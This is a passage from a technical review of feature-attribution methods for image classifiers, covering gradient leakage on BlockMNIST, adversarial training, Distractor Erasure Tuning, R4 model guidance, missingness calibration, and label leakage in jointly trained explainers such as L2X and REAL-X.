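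Five other methods also highlighted the null block: integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures the change in the score. On BlockMNIST-Top, all five highlighted only the digit, except for LRP on the ResNet, which still highlighted the null block. LRP was also the only method that still highlighted the null block on the adversarially trained ResNet. Changing the data or the training corrected the other methods' errors, so LRP's remaining errors probably come from the method itself.

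### Why a simple network leaks

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. In the simplest case, the label is +1 or −1 and an input consists of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, and the other nine are zero. The last five numbers never carry the label.

The proof concerns a network with a single hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU neurons. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among all networks with the same total size of weights, this is one whose least confident correct answer is as confident as possible. Shah and colleagues found a max-margin classifier for their task that needs only two kinds of neuron. Apart from a constant factor, its output is

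f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

A positive output means the label +1. The output depends on the input only through the sum s, so wherever the signal is, the gradient is equally large at all five positions and zero at the last five. The network has learned which positions can carry the label, but its gradient does not show which one carries it in a given example.

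Adding the positions together gives a larger margin than using a separate detector for each position. The same two kinds of neuron help with every example, whereas a network with separate detectors would have to divide its weights among them.

Adversarial training seems to favour separate detectors anyway. Shah and colleagues conjecture that for a limit ε close to 0.5 it leads to a network whose output, again apart from a constant factor, is

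f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(3x_i − 1) − ReLU(−3x_i − 1)], for i = 1 to 5

Each detector stays off unless the absolute value of its number exceeds 1/3, so empty positions have a gradient of zero. Suppose the signal is +1 at position 3 and an attacker lowers each of the first five numbers by 0.3.

| | Standard network | Network with separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with a nonzero gradient | 1 to 5, all equal | 3 only |
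| Output for the original input | 2 | 2 |
| Output after the attack | −1 | 1.1 |

The attack reduces the sum from 1 to −0.5, mostly by changing empty positions, and this flips the standard network's prediction. The other network is unaffected by the small changes at those positions and still predicts correctly. The leaked gradients thus accurately describe a real weakness in the standard network.

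Contrastive maps would not solve this problem, because the output f corresponds to the difference between two logits, and the unwanted gradient is therefore part of the contrast. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve it here, but only because the empty positions contain zeros. The null block in BlockMNIST is not empty, and integrated gradients leaked there even though they include such a multiplication.

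The theorem allows a little noise in the input, but it assumes that training converges and shows only that one max-margin classifier leaks, not that every one does. Ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved as it predicts. Shah and colleagues have no proof for adversarial training, but in their experiment with a limit of 0.35, the gradient clearly highlighted the signal's position, which is consistent with the conjecture.

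### The network's share of the problem

The near-identical maps from layer-wise relevance propagation were mostly due to the method. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the method stays the same and only the training changes, so the improvement must come from the network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of attribution methods confuse the method's effects with the network's. These tests add slight noise to an image and treat a change in the map as a fault of the method. But in one of their examples, faint noise made a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and a map should change when the prediction does.

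Whether leakage counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know. The gradient at the null block correctly describes how the logit would change if those pixels changed. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a reader would think the highlighted square was a reason for the prediction.

Adversarial training reduces the gradient where the network doesn't need it. If the limit ε applies to each pixel separately and is small, the loss on the worst altered image is approximately

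L(x) + ε · Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

where L is the ordinary loss. The second term penalises sensitivity at every pixel, so sensitivity tends to survive only where it helps to classify the image.

Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images from the real datasets, although not on BlockMNIST. Srinivas and Fleuret's modified training, described in the previous section, also reduced accuracy while making gradients more informative. Retraining cannot explain a decision the old network has already made. It also does not make the new network inherently interpretable, because the computation is as hard to follow as before, even though the gradients are a better guide to the label.

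### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reproduces feature leakage on BlockMNIST, using integrated gradients on a standard network with 99.17% accuracy. Its remedy is to edit the trained network using a single cleaned example. This markedly reduced leakage without reducing accuracy and worked better than fine-tuning on 20 cleaned examples. Better attributions may therefore not require lower accuracy, at least on a dataset this simple. In a real photograph, though, someone would presumably have to know which parts to clean.

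Adversarial training and similar methods also make training about four times slower, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) estimate in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They propose a higher learning rate as a faster alternative. In their tests on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, it made gradient maps more stable under small changes to the input. In the transformer, however, the techniques that stabilised gradients often failed to stabilise ordinary attention maps and could make them less stable. They attribute this to the softmax that normalises the attention weights.

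But as Shah and colleagues note, a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable and explains nothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not measure whether the stabilised gradients highlight pixels that carry the label, and Shah and colleagues tested only perceptrons and convolutional networks. It is therefore unclear whether the gradients of a standard vision transformer leak in the same way, and whether adversarial training would prevent this.

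## Distractor Erasure Tuning: changing the model so that its attributions improve

Shah and colleagues improved gradient maps by training networks adversarially. Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) instead starts with a trained network and adjusts its weights until erasing the irrelevant parts of an image no longer changes the output. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) introduced the method as Verifiability Tuning in *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, then revised and renamed it for *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, published at NeurIPS the same year. In the revised paper, they claim that DiET combines the convenience of post hoc explanations with the faithfulness of inherently interpretable models.

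### The smallest mask that preserves the output

Bhalla and colleagues use the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. The sky in a photograph of a camel should be irrelevant. Erasing the sky is an unreliable way to check this because, as in the deletion test, painting it grey may change the output just by making the picture look unnatural.

Their attribution is a mask m with a 1 for every pixel it keeps and a 0 for every pixel it erases. Erased pixels receive values q from a chosen distribution Q, such as a uniform colour near the average of the dataset. Pixel by pixel, the altered image is

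x_s = m · x + (1 − m) · q

If f_c is the network's probability for class c, the attribution is the mask with the fewest 1s for which the average over q of

Σ_c |f_c(x_s) − f_c(x)|

is at most a small number ε. A pixel is therefore either important or not, with no degrees in between.

The table gives invented results for a camel photograph with three regions. With two classes, the sum is twice the change in the probability of "camel".

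| Region erased | Original network, probability of camel | Sum of changes | Tuned network, probability of camel | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Sky | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Sand | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Camel | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

Suppose ε is 0.1 and erasing several regions together changes the output at least as much as erasing any one of them. The smallest acceptable mask for the original network is then the whole photograph, which explains nothing, while the smallest for the tuned network contains only the camel and the sand.

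Bhalla and colleagues fix the distribution Q that fills the erased pixels and look for networks that suit it, since finding a better filling than grey would mean searching over every possible Q. In the revised paper, a network is Q-robust if no other distribution would give it smaller masks on average. Q-robustness concerns only the complete erasure of irrelevant pixels, unlike adversarial training, which makes a network tolerate small changes to any pixel.

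### Signal, distractor and the theorem

To say which mask is correct, *Discriminative Feature Attributions* divides each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that meets two conditions:

- The signal alone predicts the label as well as the whole image does.
- The remaining pixels, the distractor, carry no information about the label.

This division depends on the data and not on any network. If photographers usually find camels on sand, the sand belongs to the signal.

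Under the paper's theorem, the smallest masks recover the signal exactly if three assumptions hold. The network must be Q-robust. It must also be Bayes-optimal, meaning it outputs the true probability of each class given the image. The signal must be non-redundant, meaning no smaller set of pixels would satisfy the first condition by itself. Optimality is needed because a network that gives every image the same output has empty masks whatever the filling.

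The proof starts from an ideal filling, which replaces the erased distractor with distractors from the dataset. The result still looks like a real image, so a Bayes-optimal network's output stays the same as long as the mask keeps the signal. A Q-robust network's masks are no larger with Q than with this ideal filling, and the proof's conclusion is that the two sets of masks are identical.

That last step does not follow, because the masks could be smaller. Bayes-optimality determines the network's outputs only for real images, so its outputs for partly grey images could be anything. A mask that leaves out part of the signal could then preserve the output, for example if the mask's shape revealed the class. The next section discusses this problem.

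Even without this gap, the non-redundancy assumption is very restrictive. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, pixel 1 always equals the label, and all other pixels are random. The signal is pixel 1, which is non-redundant. Now suppose pixel 2 is an exact copy of pixel 1.

| Pixels kept | Do they predict the label? | Do the erased pixels carry information about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | Yes | Yes, through pixel 2 |
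| Pixel 2 | Yes | Yes, through pixel 1 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | Yes | No |

The signal now consists of both pixels, but either one is enough to predict the label, so the theorem no longer applies. If the network can use either pixel when the other is grey, the smallest mask keeps one of them arbitrarily and marks its equally informative copy as unimportant.

Most photographs contain this kind of duplication. Neighbouring pixels are similar, and a zebra is recognisable from either its head or its hindquarters. The first version of the paper built non-redundancy into the definition of a signal, so a dataset with a copied pixel had no valid division. The revised definition gives every dataset a division, since in the worst case the whole image is signal, but the theorem still covers only non-redundant datasets.

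### The algorithm

In practice nobody knows the correct masks or has a Q-robust network, so DiET improves both in turn:

1. Copy the original network f_b to make a new network f_v, and give every training image a mask that keeps all its pixels.
2. Hold f_v fixed and adjust the masks to minimise the number of pixels kept plus the change in f_v's output. At this stage, mask values can lie between 0 and 1.
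3. Round every mask to 0s and 1s, erasing a larger share of the pixels in each round.
4. Hold the masks fixed and retrain f_v to minimise ‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_s)‖₁ + ‖f_b(x) − f_v(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences between probabilities.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat for a set number of rounds.

The first term in step 4 makes the network give an image the same output with and without the erased pixels. The second keeps its predictions close to the original network's. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by giving every image the same output.

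The rounding in step 3 is gradual because sudden rounding makes the optimisation unstable, an approach taken from methods that shrink networks by removing weights. The masks have a lower resolution than the images, which makes them easier to read. No second network predicts the masks, so explaining a new image presumably means repeating step 2.

The theorem assumes the smallest possible masks, but finding these is generally infeasible. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) study the similar problem of finding the fewest pixels that preserve the predicted class when all others take fixed values. They prove that this is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even approximating the size of the smallest set well is NP-hard. Finding DiET's masks is unlikely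 to be easier, because they must preserve all the class probabilities. Step 2 finds small masks but cannot guarantee that they are the smallest.

### How well the masks match a known signal

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, using ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. All the networks reached more than 96% accuracy before tuning.

- Hard MNIST places a handwritten digit at a random position on a coloured background, along with smaller digits and patches of noise. The signal is the large digit.
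- The chest X-ray set has two labels, "normal" and "pneumonia". The researchers added a small, barely visible patch of noise to every normal image. When they put the patch on the pneumonia images instead, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so the network relied on the patch.
- The third set is a selection from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with dark, blonde and grey hair as its classes. The researchers made glasses more common among people with dark hair. Nobody knows the full signal here.

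To score a map on the first two datasets, the researchers took as many of its top-ranked pixels as the signal contained. They then divided the number of pixels the two sets shared by the number in either set, so a perfect map scores 1. The table also includes networks that they had trained, without losing accuracy, to have misleading gradients concentrated in the top left corner of every image.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray | Hard MNIST, misleading gradients | Chest X-ray, misleading gradients |
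|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 | – | – |
| B-cos network | 0.465 | Did not converge | – | – |

FullGrad adds the contributions of the network's constant terms to the gradient map. SHAP scores a feature by the average effect of adding it to different combinations of other features.

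Since the two sets are the same size, a score of 0.461 means that roughly 63% of the selected pixels belonged to the digit, compared with 56% for FullGrad. On the X-rays, the figures are about 90% and 69%. Part of the shortfall on Hard MNIST may come from the low resolution of the masks, which can't follow the thin strokes of a digit.

DiET's advantage was much larger on the networks with misleading gradients, although its own score on the X-rays also fell considerably. The gradients are misleading at real images, whereas DiET compares outputs for many partly erased versions of each image and then retrains the network. DiET is also unaffected by the logit-shift problem from the section on contrastive attributions, because it compares probabilities instead of logits.

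B-cos networks, described in a later section, are inherently interpretable image models. On Hard MNIST, one scored 0.465 for overlap with the signal, practically the same as DiET. DiET can therefore match an interpretable model on this measure while keeping an ordinary architecture. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* also reports that training a B-cos network on the X-rays never converged, but one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether such networks suit medical images.

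The CelebA masks revealed patterns the researchers had not planned. For blonde hair, DiET highlighted the hair, while the other methods highlighted the eyes. For grey hair, it also highlighted wrinkles and bow ties, presumably because many of the grey-haired people were older men. Someone could test this explanation by changing the training data, as with Grad-CAM's maps of doctors and nurses.

### Did the retraining cause the improvement?

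According to the revised paper, attributions are poor because networks react when distractors are erased. Its most direct test of this is to erase the true distractor and add up the changes in the probabilities, which total at most 2.

| Network | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.107 | 0.0032 |
| Tuned with DiET | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Trained with random erasures | 0.167 | 0.0536 |

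Tuning made both networks more stable, but training with random erasures did not. However, the original X-ray network's predictions hardly changed under erasure, and its gradient map still scored only 0.017, so something other than instability must have made the map poor. Shah and colleagues also found stable predictions with poor gradient maps on BlockMNIST.

DiET's high score on the X-rays may therefore come more from its search for small masks than from the retraining. The researchers could have checked this by measuring the overlap score for masks found on the original network, or for FullGrad maps of the tuned one, but they report neither.

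### One mask for all classes

DiET's masks are discriminative only in the sense that they aim to keep pixels with information about the label. They aren't class-discriminative, because the definition has no target class. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a zebra and an elephant probabilities of 0.6 for the zebra and 0.4 for the elephant. If erasing the elephant raises the zebra's probability to 0.95, the two probabilities change by a total of 0.7. The mask must therefore keep both animals, and it is the same for both classes.

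Applying the condition to one class at a time would not help. The zebra's mask would still have to keep the elephant, because the elephant holds the zebra's probability down to 0.6. The condition would have to be that the target's probability does not fall, which would let each animal's mask drop the other animal.

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* criticises Grad-CAM and FullGrad maps as "relatively class invariant", meaning that they tend to highlight the centre of the image whatever its class. This criticism is based on comparing maps across different images. If only the target class changes and the image stays the same, DiET's mask cannot change, while Grad-CAM's map usually does.

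The masks also work poorly for a class that the network recognises by what is missing. Pneumonia images in the X-ray set have no noise patch. If the tuned network predicts pneumonia whenever it finds no patch, it probably also predicts pneumonia for a blank image, so the smallest mask would be empty. An empty mask doesn't show where a patch would have changed the prediction. The paired images of Eckstein and colleagues work better in this case.

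### What the masks leave out

The definition of the signal requires the erased pixels to carry no information about the label. The researchers checked this on CelebA by erasing pixels in different orders and measuring the tuned network's accuracy.

| Share of pixels erased | Least important first | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
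| 60% | 96.7% | 82.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 58.7% | 33.9% |

The researchers conclude that no pixels outside the highlighted regions contain information about the label. The order of erasure makes a large difference, so the ranking is clearly meaningful. But the results also suggest that the signal is redundant, because the most important 20% of the pixels were enough for 96.0% accuracy and the other 80% were still enough for 77.2%. The theorem's non-redundancy assumption therefore seems to fail on the only one of the three datasets whose signal the researchers did not construct.

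The low accuracy in the bottom right corner of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows only that the tuned network could not predict the label from the least important 20% of the pixels. A network trained on those pixels might predict it, as in Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments.

### Whether the tuned network still explains the original

On test images, the tuned networks agreed with the originals 99.6% of the time on Hard MNIST, 100% on the X-rays and 99.5% on CelebA. With the distractors erased, agreement was 98.7%, 100% and 97.5%. Bhalla and colleagues present this as evidence that the tuned networks are faithful to the originals.

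Rudin's argument about COMPAS applies here, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The copied pixel shows how DiET might cause this. Suppose the original network decides between the labels using the logit difference x₁ + x₂, where pixels 1 and 2 both equal the label. Suppose also that the mask keeps only pixel 1, and that tuning changes the logit difference to 2x₁. For an image labelled +1, the probabilities of the correct label are as follows:

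| Network | Full image | Pixel 2 erased | Pixel 1 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x₁ + x₂ | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tuned, 2x₁ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The tuned network matches the original on every real image, and its output stays the same when pixel 2 is erased, so both terms of the training loss are zero. The original network has a higher loss because erasing pixel 2 lowers its confidence. The mask correctly explains the tuned network, but the original relied equally on pixel 2, which the mask leaves out.

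The revised paper's noise tests confirm that tuning changes how a network behaves away from real images. With strong random noise added to the Hard MNIST images, the original network classified 17.6% of them correctly and the tuned network 61%. The higher accuracy is a welcome side effect, but the two networks can't be doing the same computation if they react so differently to noise.

The problem matters less if people use the tuned network instead of the original, since the masks then explain the network that makes the decisions. A hospital could tune its network before deploying it. But the masks may not explain decisions the original network has already made.

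Like adversarial training, DiET does not make a network inherently interpretable. The tuned network still computes its predictions from the whole image. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* acknowledges that an attribution shows which features matter but not how they relate to the output.

### Training on the test

In another version of the deletion test, the researchers erased the lowest-ranked pixels and checked whether the model stayed accurate. DiET did best overall on all three datasets. With 90% of the pixels erased, its accuracy on Hard MNIST was 97.7%. But DiET trains a network to give the same output after this kind of erasure, while the other methods were applied to networks without such training. This advantage may also explain why DiET clearly beat the B-cos network on this test, since the maps from both overlapped equally well with the digits.

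The researchers partly answer this objection by testing DiET's masks on the original networks, which had not been trained on images with erased pixels. The masks still generally did better than gradient-based maps. The overlap scores are better evidence that the masks find the right pixels, because they don't involve erasure.

All this evidence comes from small tasks with at most ten classes, and in two of the datasets the researchers inserted the signal themselves. DiET also needs access to the network's weights and training data, and must optimise a mask for every training image.

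To reduce this burden, the researchers tuned a Hard MNIST network on 1,500 images instead of the full 8,835. The images came from outside the training set and needed no labels, because both terms of the loss compare one network output with another.

| Share of pixels erased | Accuracy, tuned on the training set | Accuracy, tuned on 1,500 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
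| 98% | 73.8% | 69.1% |

The loss is small, which suggests that DiET could work with limited data. Changing how much the filling colour varied also made little difference. Both checks used only Hard MNIST, where the digit stands apart from its surroundings. The first version of the paper included a warning that attributions are inapplicable when the entire input is signal, but the revised discussion omits it.

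### Guiding a network with human masks

DiET does not remove shortcuts, the accidental patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. It treats the noise patch on the X-rays as signal, and the tuned network keeps using it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this by having people or other software mark irrelevant features with masks before training. The network then learns not to respond to those features.

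An earlier method, called right for the right reasons, adds a penalty for large gradients at the marked features. This can fail where the gradient is misleadingly zero, as it is at x = 2 for the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the input:

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m · ∇f(x + m · ξ)‖

Here m is 1 for irrelevant features, the opposite of DiET's convention, so the search changes only those features. If the largest gradient it finds is small, changing the irrelevant features by less than ε can't alter the output much. If ε is greater than 1, the search reaches values of x below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the penalty is no longer zero.

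Finding this maximum exactly is intractable, so the method, R4, has three versions. The first tries random changes, the second follows the gradient towards worse changes, and the third uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper limit. The researchers measured accuracy on the group of examples where each network did worst, such as skin images without the coloured patches that often appear beside harmless lesions.

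| Dataset | Ordinary training | Right for the right reasons | Best earlier method | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a shortcut added | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with a shortcut added | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with a shortcut added | 0.1% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

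The last column slightly overstates R4's performance because it shows the best version for each dataset, and some results varied considerably between runs. Even so, the improvement appears on all five datasets, including the text dataset, where the researchers used the language model BERT. They also tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs with human annotations. The model became relatively more sensitive to the relevant features, while its accuracy stayed at 99.1%.

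Ghitu and colleagues report that masks for a fifth of the training examples can be enough, and that the accuracy of the masks matters more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because the network learned to ignore useful features, while masks that were too small had little effect. The method can backfire when the data contain several shortcuts, since a network that stops using one may rely more on another.

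R4 changes which features the network uses, whereas DiET is mainly meant to reveal them. The paper does not compare the two, but they could complement each other, since DiET might uncover a shortcut such as the bow ties, which a person could then mark as irrelevant for R4 to suppress. R4 would not make the maps class-discriminative, because each image has a single mask of irrelevant features for all classes.

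### Learning the mask, or correcting only the output

Bassan and colleagues propose another way to obtain small masks. They train a network to output both a prediction and a selection of input features. The loss rewards correct predictions and small selections, and penalises any selection that fails to preserve the predicted class when other values replace the remaining features. Those values can be fixed, random or chosen adversarially to disrupt the prediction as much as possible.

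This gives an explanation in a single pass through the network, without DiET's search for each image. It is also slightly closer to a class-discriminative explanation, because the selection only has to preserve the predicted class. For the photograph of the zebra and the elephant, it can leave out the elephant. But it gives no map for the classes the network did not predict. The prediction still comes from the whole image, so the selection isn't a step in computing it.

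Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, question whether the network needs retraining. In their main example, a vision transformer finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. Such errors tend to favour one class, so simply correcting the logits might fix many of them. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z of an erased image with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected predictions match those for the complete images.

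For example, suppose blacked-out scans with a visible tumour have logits of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour", and scans of healthy brains have logits of 3 and −1. Adding 2 to the tumour logit gives 2 and 3 for the scans with a tumour, and 3 and 1 for the healthy ones, so both predictions are correct. But if erasing pixels gave a scan with a tumour and a healthy scan the same logits, no correction of this kind could distinguish them.

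Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, and report that it often matched or beat retraining and changes to the architecture. One of their measures compares only how often each class is predicted before and after erasure, and a correction could improve that measure without getting more individual cases right. On the brain scans, however, MCal also improved two standard attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. (LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for partly erased inputs.) The features these methods ranked highest became better at preserving the original prediction.

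These results weaken the case for changing the network's weights, at least when the main problem is a bias towards one class. MCal leaves the network unchanged, so it avoids most of the doubt about whether a tuned copy's attributions still explain the original. SHAP and LIME can also explain any class's score, so their maps can change with the target class, but DiET's masks cannot. Sridhar and colleagues did not test whether the correction makes the maps for different classes easier to tell apart.

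## Label leakage: when the choice of features gives away the answer

Distractor Erasure Tuning favours a mask if the network's output stays the same when it receives only the pixels the mask keeps. Many of the tests in earlier sections also judge an attribution by how well a network predicts the label from part of the image, and a useless mask can get a perfect score on such tests.

Suppose an explainer blacks out all but one pixel of each photograph, keeping a pixel on the left if the photograph shows a cat and one on the right if it shows a dog. The colour of that pixel carries no information about the animal. But if the explainer always identifies the animal correctly, a new classifier trained on the masked photographs will be 100% accurate, because it can learn that a pixel on the left means a cat. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath,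 2024) uses this example and calls such explanations "encoding".

### How joint training produces a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that some popular methods learn such codes. Two of these methods, L2X and INVASE, train a pair of networks together. The selector receives the whole input and chooses some features. The predictor receives only those features, with a fixed value in place of the others, and predicts the label. Training maximises the average of

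log q(y | x_s) − λ · R(s)

where q(y | x_s) is the predictor's probability for the correct label, R(s) grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. L2X fixes the number of features instead of penalising it.

The selector is a black box, and the objective rewards it for making the decision itself, even though the design looks inherently interpretable because the predictor has no access to features that were not selected. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector classifies the input and uses a different feature to signal each class. It can also signal uncertainty, for example with a handwritten digit from MNIST, whose 784 pixels allow more than 300,000 selections of at most two pixels. Each selection could stand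 for a different set of class probabilities.

L2X came close to this extreme on MNIST. With only one pixel per image, it identified the ten digits with 96.0% accuracy.

Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, heart imaging helps predict mortality if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can pick the heart image for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever selecting troponin, because the choice of image already reveals the troponin result. The explanation then includes a relevant image but omits the troponin result that made it relevant.

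### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, an evaluator network trained on randomly masked inputs, to detect these codes. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the input, so the mask carries no information about the label. The evaluator can learn only how the values of the remaining features predict the label. Its accuracy on the cat and dog pixels should be about 50%.

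REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector looks for a small set of features from which this predictor can identify the label. For comparison, the researchers built BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The results on MNIST were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
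|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Without the code, L2X's single pixels were barely more useful than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. The large drop for BASE-X suggests that the problem comes from joint training, not the optimisation procedure.

On three synthetic datasets, the sign of one feature determined which others affected the label. REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method. The radiologists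 judged whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis, not whether a classifier used them.

EVAL-X has to make good predictions from every subset of features, which is difficult. For the synthetic data, which had 11 features, the researchers checked it against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models did, but REAL-X ranked first under both. The same check is impossible for images with 784 pixels because they have too many subsets to train a model for each.

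### Leakage through the shape of a mask

Remove-and-retrain and DiffROAR train new networks on images masked by the attribution method, so these networks can also learn a code. To measure how much information the masks contain, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on masks of CIFAR-10 images without any of the pixel values. With the best of eight attribution methods, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Nobody designed the masks to encode anything, but they probably reveal the class because they often trace the outline of the object, which is enough to recognise a horse, for example.

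Rong and colleagues use mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy of the retrained network. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the pixel values. But if every erased pixel has the same colour, the network can recover the mask from the image. The last term is then zero, and the result includes all the information in the mask.

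This leakage can cause remove-and-retrain to give a good map a low score. If removing the most important pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, the retrained network may still recognise the horse from its shape.

To reduce this leakage, the researchers fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed area harder to detect. With a single fill colour, the ranking of attribution methods when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking when the least important were removed first. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also moved the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients from last to first among four variants when the most important pixels were removed first. Leakage may therefore partly explain SmoothGrad's poor results in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, although most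 of those experiments used other datasets.

The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping it cut computing time by about 99%. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* also avoids visible holes. It plants a trigger in an image and then replaces the highlighted pixels with those of the clean original.

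### Maps computed for the true label

Encoding explanations can leak a prediction even when the explainer has no access to the correct label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe a different problem, which arises when researchers compute an attribution map for the correct label and then test how well the highlighted features predict that label. This problem affects any method whose map depends on the class, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM.

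The three-feature classifier from the first section illustrates this. Its maps were (3, 2, 0) for class A and (3, 0, 1) for class B. Suppose its probabilities are correct for complete inputs and for inputs with a feature erased. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

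| Features kept | Probability of A | KL divergence from the full result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, the top two for A | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 1 and 3, the top two for B | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.73 | 0 |

Among inputs like this one, 73% belong to A and 27% to B, so no classifier can be more than 73% accurate on them. But if a researcher keeps the top two features for the true label, the classifier predicts A whenever the label is A and B whenever it is B. Its accuracy rises to 100% because the researcher used the label to choose which features to erase. EVAL-X would not detect this leak, since it doesn't depend on inferring the label from the positions of the features.

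Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, when they computed the maps for the true label, many of the methods did better with a subset of the features than with all of them. Errors in the evaluator could explain some of this, but the excess over the full-feature result was much smaller for methods that cannot leak on average.

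Computing the map for the predicted class prevents leakage on average, because the map then depends only on the input. The map can still make the prediction look too certain. In the example above, a user who saw only the top two features for A would estimate the probability of A at 0.88 instead of 0.73.

The researchers therefore propose attributions that preserve the whole distribution of class probabilities. A set of features s has the value

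v(s) = −Σ_c p_c(x) · log[p_c(x) / p_c(x_s)]

which is the negative of the KL divergence. SHAP-KL scores each feature by how much it raises this value on average when added to different sets of other features. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate the same scores in one pass. REAL-X also belongs to this group.

To compare these methods with class-dependent maps for the predicted class, the researchers added features in order of importance and averaged the log-probability of the correct label. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

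| Data | Best distribution-preserving method | Best class-dependent method |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 (REAL-X) | −0.069 (Grad-CAM) |
| Retinal photographs | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) | −1.443 (integrated gradients) |
| Discharge notes | −0.618 (SHAP-KL) | −0.614 (LIME and a SHAP variant) |
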